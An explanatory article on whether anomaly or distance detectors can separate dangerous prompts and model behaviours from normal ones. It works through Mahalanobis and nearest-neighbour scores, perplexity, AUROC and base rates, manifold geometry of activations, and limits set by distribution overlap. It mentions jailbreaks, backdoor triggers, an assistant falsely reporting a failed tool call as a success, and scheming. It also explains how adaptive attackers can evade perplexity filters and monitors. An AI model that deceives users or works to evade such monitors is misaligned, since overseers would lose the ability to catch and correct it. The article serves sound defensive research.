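# Are dangerous inputs and behaviors of AI models geometrically separable from normal ones?

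## What does it mean to detect danger by distance from normal data?

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning for finding observations unlike the rest of a data set. Banks use it to spot stolen cards, and network administrators use it to spot intruders. It is useful because it needs few or no examples of what they are looking for. A bank has records of millions of ordinary payments but comparatively few frauds, and next year's frauds may look nothing like this year's. The bank therefore builds a statistical description of ordinary payments and investigates any payment that fits it badly.

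Developers of AI models face a similar problem. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and be honest with users, but they can only train against failures that somebody has thought of. Some proposed safeguards therefore work like the bank's. The developer collects a sample of normal material, the reference data, and flags any new item whose measured distance from that sample exceeds a threshold. This kind of rule is a distance detector. An item is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely to have come from the distribution behind the reference data.

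For safety this helps only to the extent that "far from normal" and "dangerous" pick out the same items.

### Inputs and activations as points

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Text has no built-in coordinates like these, but a neural network turns any input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each list is also a point.

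The choice of space in which to measure distance matters. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that, measured pixel by pixel, a picture of a dog can be closer to a picture of a cat with similar fur than pictures of different cat breeds are to each other. Activations from late in a network tend to reflect what a picture or sentence is about, which is one reason many detectors use them. They can also be more compact than the input. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used an image classifier that condenses each 32-by-32-pixel picture to 512 numbers.

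"Danger" can lie in a model's input or in its behavior. A jailbreak is a dangerous input, a prompt written to make a model give output its safety training should prevent. A backdoor trigger is an input feature that switches on a hidden behavior someone planted in the model during training. The trigger may be harmless in itself, such as a phrase or a small mark in the corner of an image. Harmful behaviors include deceiving users, flattering them at the expense of the truth (sycophancy), and scheming, where a model works toward aims it conceals. These can follow an ordinary prompt, so a detector that reads only prompts cannot catch a lie in answer to a normal question. It would need reference data on normal answers, or on the activations that accompany them.

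The main alternative to a distance detector is a guard model, a classifier that developers train on labelled examples of safe and unsafe conversations. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, sum up the contrast as two questions: "is this safe?" for the guard model and "is this something I've seen before?" for the OOD detector. In their illustration, an assistant can operate other software, such as a to-do list, and in all the training conversations those operations succeed and carry the label "safe". Then one operation fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model passes the conversation, because everything of that sort was safe in training, while the OOD detector flags it because of the unfamiliar error. (The illustration flatters the method. In the experiments themselves,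 the monitors caught very few conversations of this type.)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) distinguishes "anomaly detection", which treats everything unusual as suspect, from "policy detection", which starts from a decision about what is undesirable.

Unusual data is often harmless. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from their reference data. Their guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model combined with a distance detector flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced that to 7.6%. "Normal" here therefore means only "similar to what the developer happened to collect".

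### Ways to measure the distance

Ordinary straight-line distance treats all directions alike, but data usually vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose normal points form a cloud around (0, 0), with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the typical spread is 10 along the first and 1 along the second. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both 10 units from the center, but (10, 0) is unremarkable while (0, 10) is far outside the expected range.

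Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by scaling each direction according to how much the reference data vary along it:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new point, μ is the mean of the reference data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of that data. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together. The ᵀ turns a column into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. In the example, the formula reduces to √(x₁²/100 + x₂²/1), which gives 1 for (10, 0) and 10 for (0, 10).

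The off-diagonal entries also matter. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally ordinary if we check each coordinate separately, since every value is one standard deviation from the mean. But their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.0 and 4.5, because the coordinates of (1, −1) deviate in opposite directions. A detector can therefore pick up an unusual combination of features that are individually common.

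*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied the idea to the activations of image classifiers. The method computes a mean for each image class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scores a new image by its distance from the nearest class mean. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the score flagged 90.9% of images from a different dataset, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a version for language models, with one mean for known safe inputs and another for known unsafe ones. An input far from both means is flagged as out-of-distribution (OOD), which indicates that it is unfamiliar but not whether it is harmful.

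Mahalanobis distance works best when the reference data form an oval cloud with the bell-shaped density of a normal distribution. Sun and colleagues' classifier activations failed a statistical test for this. They proposed a nearest-neighbor score instead, which is the distance from a new point to its k-th nearest reference point (k was 50 in one experiment) and doesn't require the cloud to have a particular shape. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of normal images, the nearest-neighbor score caught an average of 71% of foreign images across five collections, and Mahalanobis distance caught 62%. With the same network and reference data, Mahalanobis distance caught 91% of the images in a collection of house numbers but under 17% in a collection of scenes.

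Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and doesn't require coordinates. It is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token. If every token had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. According to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), perplexity rises immediately when a text is not fluent, contains grammatical mistakes or does not follow from what came before. This makes it well suited to detecting the strings of gibberish that some automated jailbreaks add to a prompt. But *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity and cause false alarms.

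Perplexity is also a poor guide to meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexity scores from GPT-2, an early language model, for three short sentences. "This film is good" scores 137 and "This film is bad" scores 237, but "This film is goodd", an obvious typo, scores 1,045.

### How good is a good score?

Every detector of this kind gives each item a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of dangerous items that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of normal items that are. Lowering the threshold can raise both and never lowers either, so neither figure means much without the other.

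Researchers often summarize the trade-off in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous item scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

An AUROC of 0.95 sounds close to perfect. To see what it buys, assume that normal and dangerous items both have normally distributed scores with the same variance, and let d′ be the gap between the two means in standard deviations. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, give the curve for this case, and the area under it follows:

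recall = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + d′)

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, an AUROC of 0.95 requires d′/√2 = 1.645, so d′ = 2.33. The mean dangerous score is therefore 2.33 standard deviations above the mean score of normal data. A false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at the same point, so the detector misses the half of attacks that score below it.

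| AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Real scores may have unequal variances, in which case this table does not apply. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives a more general formula, in which the AUROC is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the dangerous scores, on a scale where normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At an AUROC of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1%, recall is about 75% if the dangerous scores have twice the standard deviation of the normal ones, and about 16% if they have half.

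Trained monitors have the same problem. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, reached an AUROC of 0.957. But at a threshold certified to keep false positives within 5%, its recall was only 64%, below the preset minimum of 80%. The equal-variance formula gives about 78% for that AUROC. Because a monitor with a high AUROC can still have low recall at a low false positive rate, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures the area under the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, where a deployed system would have to operate.

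### Rare attacks

Suppose the best detector in the table screens a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. At its most sensitive setting, with 95% recall and 5% false positives, it catches 95 attacks but also flags just under 50,000 normal requests. An analyst reviewing the alarms would find about one real attack in every 527. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the alarms are more manageable, about 58 real and 1,000 false, but the detector misses the other 42 attacks.

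The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

where π is the share of attacks in the traffic. When π is tiny, the false positive rate governs nearly everything. Axelsson worked this out for a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even with perfect recall, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 makes only two thirds of the alarms real. At 1 in 1,000 the figure is around 2%, "by which time no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

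Evaluations of current detectors mostly hide this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors for misbehaving agents, including agents that have obeyed instructions an outsider planted in, say, an email. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal cases, 16% to 86% of cases were abnormal, and no evaluation varied that share. When Abbasi and colleagues set the attack rate to 2%, still 200 times the rate in the example above, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, about twelve false alarms for every true one.

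How much low precision matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm blocks the user, 50,000 false alarms in a million requests is probably intolerable. If it only sends the request to a slower check that uses more resources, the detector has cut that check's workload by 95%, and low precision may be quite acceptable.

### What has to be true for this to work

Detecting danger by distance works only if normal data occupies a limited region of the space, dangerous items lie outside that region, and the developer can estimate the distance from a finite sample.

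Ruff and colleagues use the term "concentration assumption" for the idea that normal data occupy a limited region. The region only has to contain most of the data, so it doesn't need a sharp edge. For example, a standard normal distribution extends over the whole number line, but about 95% of it lies between −1.96 and 1.96. If normal data filled the space evenly, nothing could lie outside the normal region. The manifold hypothesis is a strong version of the concentration assumption. It claims that natural data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

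General work on anomaly detection helps least with the requirement that danger lie outside the normal region. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point where normal data have low density, so anomalies lie outside the dense region by definition. Danger is not defined by density. A polite, fluent request for help with a crime is dangerous because of the help requested, however common its wording. Only evidence about particular dangers can show whether they lie outside the normal region.

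Nobody knows the true distribution of normal requests, so it has to be estimated from a sample. With 512 activations per item, the covariance matrix alone has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate. The sample may also contain unnoticed attacks, which then count as normal, and what users normally ask for changes over time.

How far these conditions hold depends on where the danger comes from. Some failures are natural, meaning that nobody designed them to escape notice, such as when a tool breaks or a user describes a situation that the developers did not foresee. Ruff and colleagues note that several standard detection methods implicitly assume anomalies are spread evenly over the space. For accidents, that may be a tolerable default. Recall on a representative set of past accidents is then a fair forecast of recall on future ones, and 95% recall means that one accident in twenty goes undetected.

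An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs inputs to evade it. Such an attacker can search the remaining 5% for an input that works, and may then be able to repeat the attack at will. *Baseline Defenses* acknowledges that its own perplexity filter has this weakness, because an attacker with full access can optimize a prompt for both harm and low perplexity. Axelsson expected in 1999 that wider use of intrusion detectors would lead to more attacks on the detectors themselves. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found one that tested an adaptive attacker. Their own experiments assume an attacker who does not adapt.

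## Do normal inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface?

Suppose a camera circles a kettle and takes 32-by-32-pixel color photos. Each photo has 3,072 coordinates, but a single number, the camera's angle, determines all of them. The photos therefore lie on a closed curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold. If the brightness of the lighting also varies, they lie on a two-dimensional surface. The manifold hypothesis extends this idea to natural data in general.

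A thin surface could help a distance detector because it leaves almost all of the space empty, giving abnormal inputs plenty of room to lie far from normal ones.

### A precise version

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, made the claim exact. Scale the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1. The hypothesis then holds, for chosen values of d, V, τ and ε, if there is a smooth surface M of dimension d, with volume at most V and reach at least τ, such that

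E[dist(x, M)²] ≤ ε

Here dist(x, M) is the distance from a random data point x to the surface, and E is the average over the data. "Volume" means length for a curve and area for a two-dimensional surface. The reach is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its center is equally close to every point on it. Tight bends make the reach smaller. Without limits on volume and reach, any finite data set would satisfy the claim, since a long enough curve can pass through all its points.

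The error ε is an average, so some normal points can lie far from the surface. If 99% of the points lie exactly on the surface and 1% lie at a distance of 1 from it, the mean squared distance is 0.01. It is also 0.01 if every point lies at a distance of 0.1. A detector that flags points by their distance from the surface would behave very differently on these two data sets, though both satisfy the hypothesis equally well.

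Fefferman and colleagues also devised an algorithm that tests the hypothesis on a random sample. It returns one of two answers. Either a suitable surface exists under looser limits (volume CV, reach τ/C and error Cε), or none exists under tighter ones (V/C, Cτ and ε/C), where C is a constant that depends only on d. For borderline data both statements are true, and either answer counts as correct. The algorithm is right with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample size is of the order of

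n = [N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε², where N = V[1/τᵈ + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)]

The number of coordinates is not in this formula, so adding pixels does not increase the sample needed. But d is in an exponent, so with τ = 0.1, the term 1/τᵈ rises from 100 when d = 2 to 10²⁰ when d = 20. The number of arithmetic steps is also exponential in n, so the theorem shows only what is possible in principle, and nobody could run the algorithm on a large collection of photos.

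### Estimating the number of dimensions

Researchers have mostly studied the easier question of how many dimensions the surface would have if it existed. This number is the intrinsic dimension of the data. If points are spread evenly along a curve, doubling the radius of a ball around one of them doubles the number of neighbors inside. On a two-dimensional surface, doubling the radius multiplies the number by four, and in d dimensions by 2ᵈ.

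The usual estimator turns this around and works from distances. Let T_j(x) be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbor. The estimate at x from k neighbors is

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(T_k(x)/T_j(x)) ]⁻¹

with the sum running from j = 1 to k − 1. In many dimensions the neighbors crowd together at similar distances, so the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0 and the estimate is large. With two neighbors, a second neighbor 10% farther away than the first gives an estimate of about 10, and one that is 1% farther gives about 100. A single point is a very noisy guide, so researchers average over many.

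Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this method to popular image collections, with k between 3 and 20. The estimated dimension was 7 to 13 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It was 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, which has small color photos of animals and vehicles with 3,072 pixel values each, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection with 150,528 pixel values per image.

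They also checked the estimator on data whose dimension they could control, with less reassuring results. They used a network that generates pictures of dogs from 128 random numbers, and held some of those numbers fixed to limit the dimension of the output. With 10 free numbers, the estimate was near 10, but with either 64 or 128, it was about 20 to 32. They also added random noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, and the estimate rose only to between 136 and 197. Other estimators gave dimensions for CIFAR-10 ranging from 7 to 96.

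So the estimate of 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet is probably too low, perhaps by a lot, and I would not rely on any particular number. But even 1,000 dimensions would be under 1% of the 150,528 in pixel space, so the broad claim that photos fill very little of that space seems safe.

### Several surfaces, or a surface with flaws

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie on several separate manifolds, each with its own dimension. A single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which seems unlikely for a varied data set. A handwritten 8, for example, can vary in more ways than a 1, which is little more than a stroke, because the two loops of the 8 can differ in size and shape. Separate manifolds also make sense because one can gradually deform any 2 into any other 2 through shapes that are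 all 2s, but deforming a 2 into an 8 produces shapes that are neither.

Brown and colleagues' evidence that the pieces are separate is indirect. Many image generators turn random numbers into pictures by a continuous function. They proved that such a generator can't produce a disconnected set of pictures from a connected set of random numbers, so it must also produce some in-between images. They compared one generator for a whole data set with a separate generator for each class, using the same total amount of computation. On MNIST, the separate generators lowered a standard measure of error from 19.1 to 13.5, while splitting the data at random raised it to 23.7. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, separate generators did much worse, which they attribute to the small number of images per class. The random split rules out extra parameters as the explanation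 for the improvement, but drawing only 2s is also easier than drawing every digit, whether or not the 2s touch the 8s. The estimated dimension varied widely between classes in five of the six data sets they measured.

A more radical possibility is that the data contain singular points, where no smooth surface fits. Up close, every part of a manifold looks like a flat piece of a line, plane or higher-dimensional space. Singular points don't look like this at any magnification. Examples include the crossing in a figure eight, the tip of a spike (a cusp) and the point where two sausages in a chain meet (a pinch point). Mathematicians can still describe many shapes with such points as stratified spaces, which are made of manifolds of different dimensions joined together. *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis* (Dey, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) described the inputs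 of language models as a stratified space.

### Testing token embeddings

A language model first replaces each token in a text with a fixed list of numbers, called a token embedding, from a table. GPT-2's table has 50,257 embeddings of 768 numbers each.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, devised a test that they could run on such tables. They note that Fefferman and colleagues never gave values for key constants. The null hypothesis of the new test is that the tokens come from a "fiber bundle", which generalizes a manifold with a boundary. A fiber bundle has a base space, which describes the data at large scales, and a fiber attached to each point of the base, which describes small-scale variation. The fibers all have the same dimension.

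For example, around a point in the middle of a long, narrow ribbon, the area within radius r grows like r² until the circle is wider than the ribbon, and then only in proportion to r. On a plot of log area against log radius, the slope falls from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues prove that in any fiber bundle the slope can fall as the radius grows, but can't rise. It would rise if, say, a token sat on a thin thread attached to a solid ball. Only the thread would be within range at small radii, giving a slope of 1, but larger radii would also include part of the ball.

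The test counts the tokens within each radius of a given token and looks for changes in the slope of that count as the radius grows. Any significant change is evidence against a manifold without a boundary, and a significant increase is also evidence against a fiber bundle. Robinson and colleagues ran these tests on every token in four open models, with a significance level of 0.001. They ran the fiber-bundle test twice, once over smaller radii and once over larger ones.

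| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fiber-bundle rejections, smaller radii | Fiber-bundle rejections, larger radii | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The rejections amount to about one token in a thousand, though Robinson and colleagues describe them as frequent. If the significance level applies to each token separately, we would expect roughly that many rejections by chance alone, as the last column shows. Chance is a less likely explanation for the most extreme results. GPT-2's lowest p-value was about 3 in 100 million, and a value that low would appear by chance somewhere among 50,257 tokens only about 0.15% of the time. So some tokens probably are irregular, but perhaps very few. Several tokens that failed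 the fiber-bundle test, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role, and Robinson and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity is one cause.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis for the other 99.9% of tokens is not evidence that they lie on a smooth surface. If a thread is attached to one end of a ribbon, a token in the middle of the ribbon still has a regular plot, and a token with few close neighbors has too little data nearby to reveal a change of slope. Rejections are ambiguous too, because a smooth surface with very tight bends can also cause them. The theory covers only radii smaller than the reach, which Robinson and colleagues had to estimate by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

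Their other argument was that the dimension varies too much from token to token. At small radii the median estimate for GPT-2 was 389, but a quarter of tokens were at 20 or below and a quarter at 531 or above. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) traced most of this variation to an artifact. Embedding tables contain a cluster of tokens whose embeddings are close to zero. Two ordinary tokens at distance ρ from the origin, in roughly perpendicular directions, are about 1.41ρ apart, but each is only about ρ from any token in the cluster. An ordinary token's two nearest neighbors therefore tend to be in the cluster, at almost equal distances, which makes the estimated dimension very high.

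Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' released code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, before and after removing the tenth of the embedding table closest to the origin. The median estimated dimension at small radii fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with an estimate above 300 fell from 82% to zero. Formal rejections fell only from three tokens to two. The correction also lowered the estimate for K3, a current model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 7,168 numbers per token, from 63 to 20.

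After the correction, dimension estimates from different regions of each table agreed to within about 10%. This weakens the case that dimension varies between regions, at least in token embeddings. Earlier reports of varying dimension need the same check. For example, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee et al., 2025) found that tokens with low intrinsic dimension often form clusters with related meanings.

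### Whole prompts and later layers

None of this directly describes normal prompts. A jailbreak and a soup recipe use tokens from the same table, so the shape of that table can't be used to tell them apart. A detector has to separate whole prompts, or the activations that a model computes from them.

Robinson and colleagues argue that irregularities carry over to sequences. If the space of single tokens is not a manifold, then the spaces of sequences of w − 1 tokens and of w tokens can't both be manifolds, where w is the maximum length of the prompt. Longer prompts therefore don't reliably remove the irregularities. They also prove that, for almost any transformer (the standard design of language models), the irregularities reach the output if one collects more than 2wd/ℓ output tokens, but no more than w. Here ℓ is the number of coordinates per token, and d is the dimension of a manifold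 that contains all the tokens. With their small-radius estimate of 389 for d, GPT-2 narrowly fails this condition, since it would need 1,038 output tokens and w is 1,024. With Quemy's corrected median of 41, it would need only 110. But the result concerns every possible sequence of tokens, most of which are gibberish, so it is little help in determining where ordinary prompts lie.

Researchers usually measure activations at the last token of a prompt, because activations there can reflect everything before it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) did this for 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text in three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The estimated dimension of the activations rose through the early layers, as in many earlier studies.

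Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension of the data stays the same or falls from one layer to the next, whether the data lie on one manifold or several. This is because almost every layer of a neural network is a Lipschitz function, meaning that it can stretch the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. Such a function can flatten a sheet into a line, but it can't spread a line into a sheet. The estimates are wrong even about which layer has the higher dimension. In the early layers, activations move away from one another, and distances to near and far neighbors grow by similar amounts. The ratios of these distances therefore approach 1, which raises the estimated dimension. The estimates closely follow a measure of how evenly the variance is spread across directions, and this may be what they actually measure.

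A language model has a finite vocabulary, so there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. A finite set of points has dimension zero, so strictly speaking, the model's activations on these prompts do not form a surface. They can still lie *near* one in Fefferman and colleagues' sense, with the surface as an approximation that ignores the gaps between points.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activations have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 22, in spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions, and that the surface curves only gently. The pattern held in small and larger models from three families. These results are probably best read as decent evidence that activations are concentrated, but much weaker evidence for any exact dimension. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that a smooth surface approximates the data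 within each small neighborhood of related meanings.

### What the shape means for a detector

If normal data lay near a flat surface, Mahalanobis distance would work very well. The data would hardly vary in directions off the surface, so even a small step in one of those directions would give a large score.

Mahalanobis distance works poorly when normal points lie on a curved surface. Suppose normal points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the center of the circle, and each coordinate has a variance of 1/2, so every normal point has a Mahalanobis distance of √2, or about 1.4. The center has a distance of 0, even though it is far from every normal point. The same problem occurs in the empty space between two separate clusters. Using one mean per class, as Lee and colleagues did for image classifiers, helps when the classes match the clusters.

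Nearest-neighbor distance avoids both problems, and a few singular tokens or prompts would barely affect it. Methods that fit a flat patch to each neighborhood would work poorly at a crossing or a cusp. But if the pieces differ in dimension or density, nearest-neighbor distances will be larger for normal points in the sparser pieces. A single threshold will then produce most of its false alarms there, and may miss abnormal points elsewhere.

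None of these pictures implies that dangerous inputs lie off the surface. The surface exists because of constraints on how the data arise. Photos follow the laws of optics, and sentences mostly follow grammar and make sense. Dangerous inputs can meet the same constraints. A photo of a bomb follows the same optics as a photo of a kettle, and a criminal request can be as fluent as any other. Most points far from the surface are visual static or strings of nonsense. In the circle example, the dangerous items could be the points on the circle between 40 and 50 degrees.

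There is some evidence of this overlap in language models. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreaks from trends in the model's internal entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Its detector separated harmful prompts from routine chat requests better than from the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, a test collection. One of these harmless prompts is a request for an email "that prompts a user for their login credentials". The paper's explanation is that the model probably processes such requests much as it processes harmful ones.

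It is also hard to tell whether an input lies on the surface. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that a different lens or file compression can leave it unclear whether a natural image is still on the surface. Even on an artificial surface that they knew exactly, they found inputs that fooled a classifier.

A nearest-neighbor detector could still catch dangerous inputs on the surface if they fell in a region with no reference data, because it measures distance from the sample rather than from the surface. But it would also flag harmless inputs in that region, as happened with Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations. The number of such gaps depends heavily on the surface's dimension. A grid with ten points along each direction needs 100 points to cover a square and 10²⁰ to cover a 20-dimensional cube. If normal prompts vary in about 20 independent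 ways, any sample a developer can collect will leave most of the surface without nearby reference data.

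## Can distance from normal data be estimated reliably?

A locksmith and a burglar can type the same question about opening a lock. No rule based only on the question can pass one and flag the other, however much its designers know about both kinds of user. Such overlap limits how accurate any detector can be.

### The ceiling set by overlap

Call the distribution of normal items P and the distribution of dangerous items Q, with densities p and q. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one set of items A:

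TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Every detector flags some set of items A. Its recall is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A), so

recall − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

Q(A) − P(A) is the integral of q − p over A, so it is largest when A contains every point where q exceeds p and no point where p exceeds q. The maximum is the total excess of q over p. Since p and q both integrate to 1, this equals the total excess of p over q, so each is half of ∫ |q − p|. Flagging some items at random doesn't increase the maximum, because it only averages the results of fixed rules.

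Suppose there are three kinds of prompt, and that normal and dangerous prompts of the same kind look alike.

| Kind of prompt | Share of normal prompts | Share of dangerous prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 90% | 0% |
| Questions about locks | 9% | 40% |
| Gibberish | 1% | 60% |

The total variation distance is 0.31 + 0.59 = 0.90, which is the largest possible gap between recall and the false positive rate. A detector that flags locks and gibberish achieves this gap, with 100% recall and 10% false positives. If the developer can tolerate only 1% false positives, the detector can flag only gibberish, and recall drops to 60%, even though the bound allows up to 91%. A large total variation distance therefore doesn't guarantee good recall at a low false positive rate.

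The ceiling applies to guard models as well as distance detectors. Measuring activations instead of prompts can't raise it, because a model computes its activations from the prompt, so any rule about activations is also a rule about prompts. Measuring activations can lower the ceiling if the network gives different prompts similar activations.

A distance detector may fall far short of the ceiling, because its developer has a sample from P and nothing from Q. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that any score that gives many different items the same value does no better than chance against some alternative distributions, even if it uses perfect knowledge of P. In one example, normal points follow a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, and the alternative moves each point onto a diagonal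 line without changing its distance from the center. Normal points have zero probability of landing on that line, so the total variation distance is 1, and a rule that flags the line would be perfect. But distance from the center has the same distribution in both cases, so a detector that uses it has an AUROC of 0.5.

### When foreign images look more likely

Another approach is to train a model to estimate the density of normal data and flag items with low density, since abnormal items rarely occur. But items that rarely occur can still have high density. The probability of a small region is roughly its density times its volume, so a region can have very high density and still be so small that normal items almost never fall in it.

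Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried the approach with image generators that can compute a density for any picture. One of them, Glow, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. It gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than unseen CIFAR-10 photos, which should have counted as normal. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the photos 3.464. This unit is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the picture, so lower figures mean higher density. Each picture has 3,072 values, which makes the gap about 3,300 bits, so the geometric mean density of the house numbers was around 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of the photos.

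A detector that flagged low densities would therefore do worse than chance. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave handwritten digits a higher density, and with two other types of generator. Averaging five copies of Glow didn't fix it. However, a model trained on house numbers gave them a higher density than CIFAR-10 photos, so the effect did not occur in reverse.

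Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that the two collections have roughly the same average pixel values but the house numbers vary less around them. Graying a picture, which reduces its variation, raised its density. Pictures of a single flat color had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that generators like Glow learn how neighboring pixels relate to each other, and house numbers and animals may share these relationships.

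Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood into two parts. For data from Q under a model M,

average log-likelihood = −KL(Q ‖ M) − H(Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly M fits Q, and H is the entropy of Q, which measures how varied its data are. A detector needs the divergence, but the score also includes the entropy. A collection of simple, similar pictures has low entropy, which can outweigh a very poor fit.

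Perplexity is also a likelihood score, averaged per token, so the same formula applies to text. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is ordinary.

### A shell far from the center

A point can have high density and still be far from typical data, even when the density is known exactly. In a standard normal distribution with 1,024 dimensions, each coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A point's squared distance from the mean is the sum of 1,024 squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum therefore has mean 1,024 and standard deviation √2,048, or about 45. The distance itself is about 32, give or take 0.7, so samples almost never fall near the mean, where density is highest.

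So nearly all points lie in a thin shell of radius 32. But the density is highest at the mean, where it is e⁵¹² (about 10²²²) times higher than in the shell. Points almost never land near the mean because the region around it has so little volume. A ball of radius 16 has only 1/2¹⁰²⁴ of the volume of a ball of radius 32. An item exactly at the mean would be extremely unusual, yet it would have the highest possible density and a Mahalanobis distance of 0.

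Information theorists call the region where the points actually fall the typical set. More exactly, it contains the sequences of independent draws whose average log-density is close to the distribution's average. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed flagging data whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. This method catches the house numbers, but it failed for a model trained on photos of celebrities' faces. The model gave CIFAR-10 photos about the same likelihoods as new faces, so no threshold on likelihood could separate the two.

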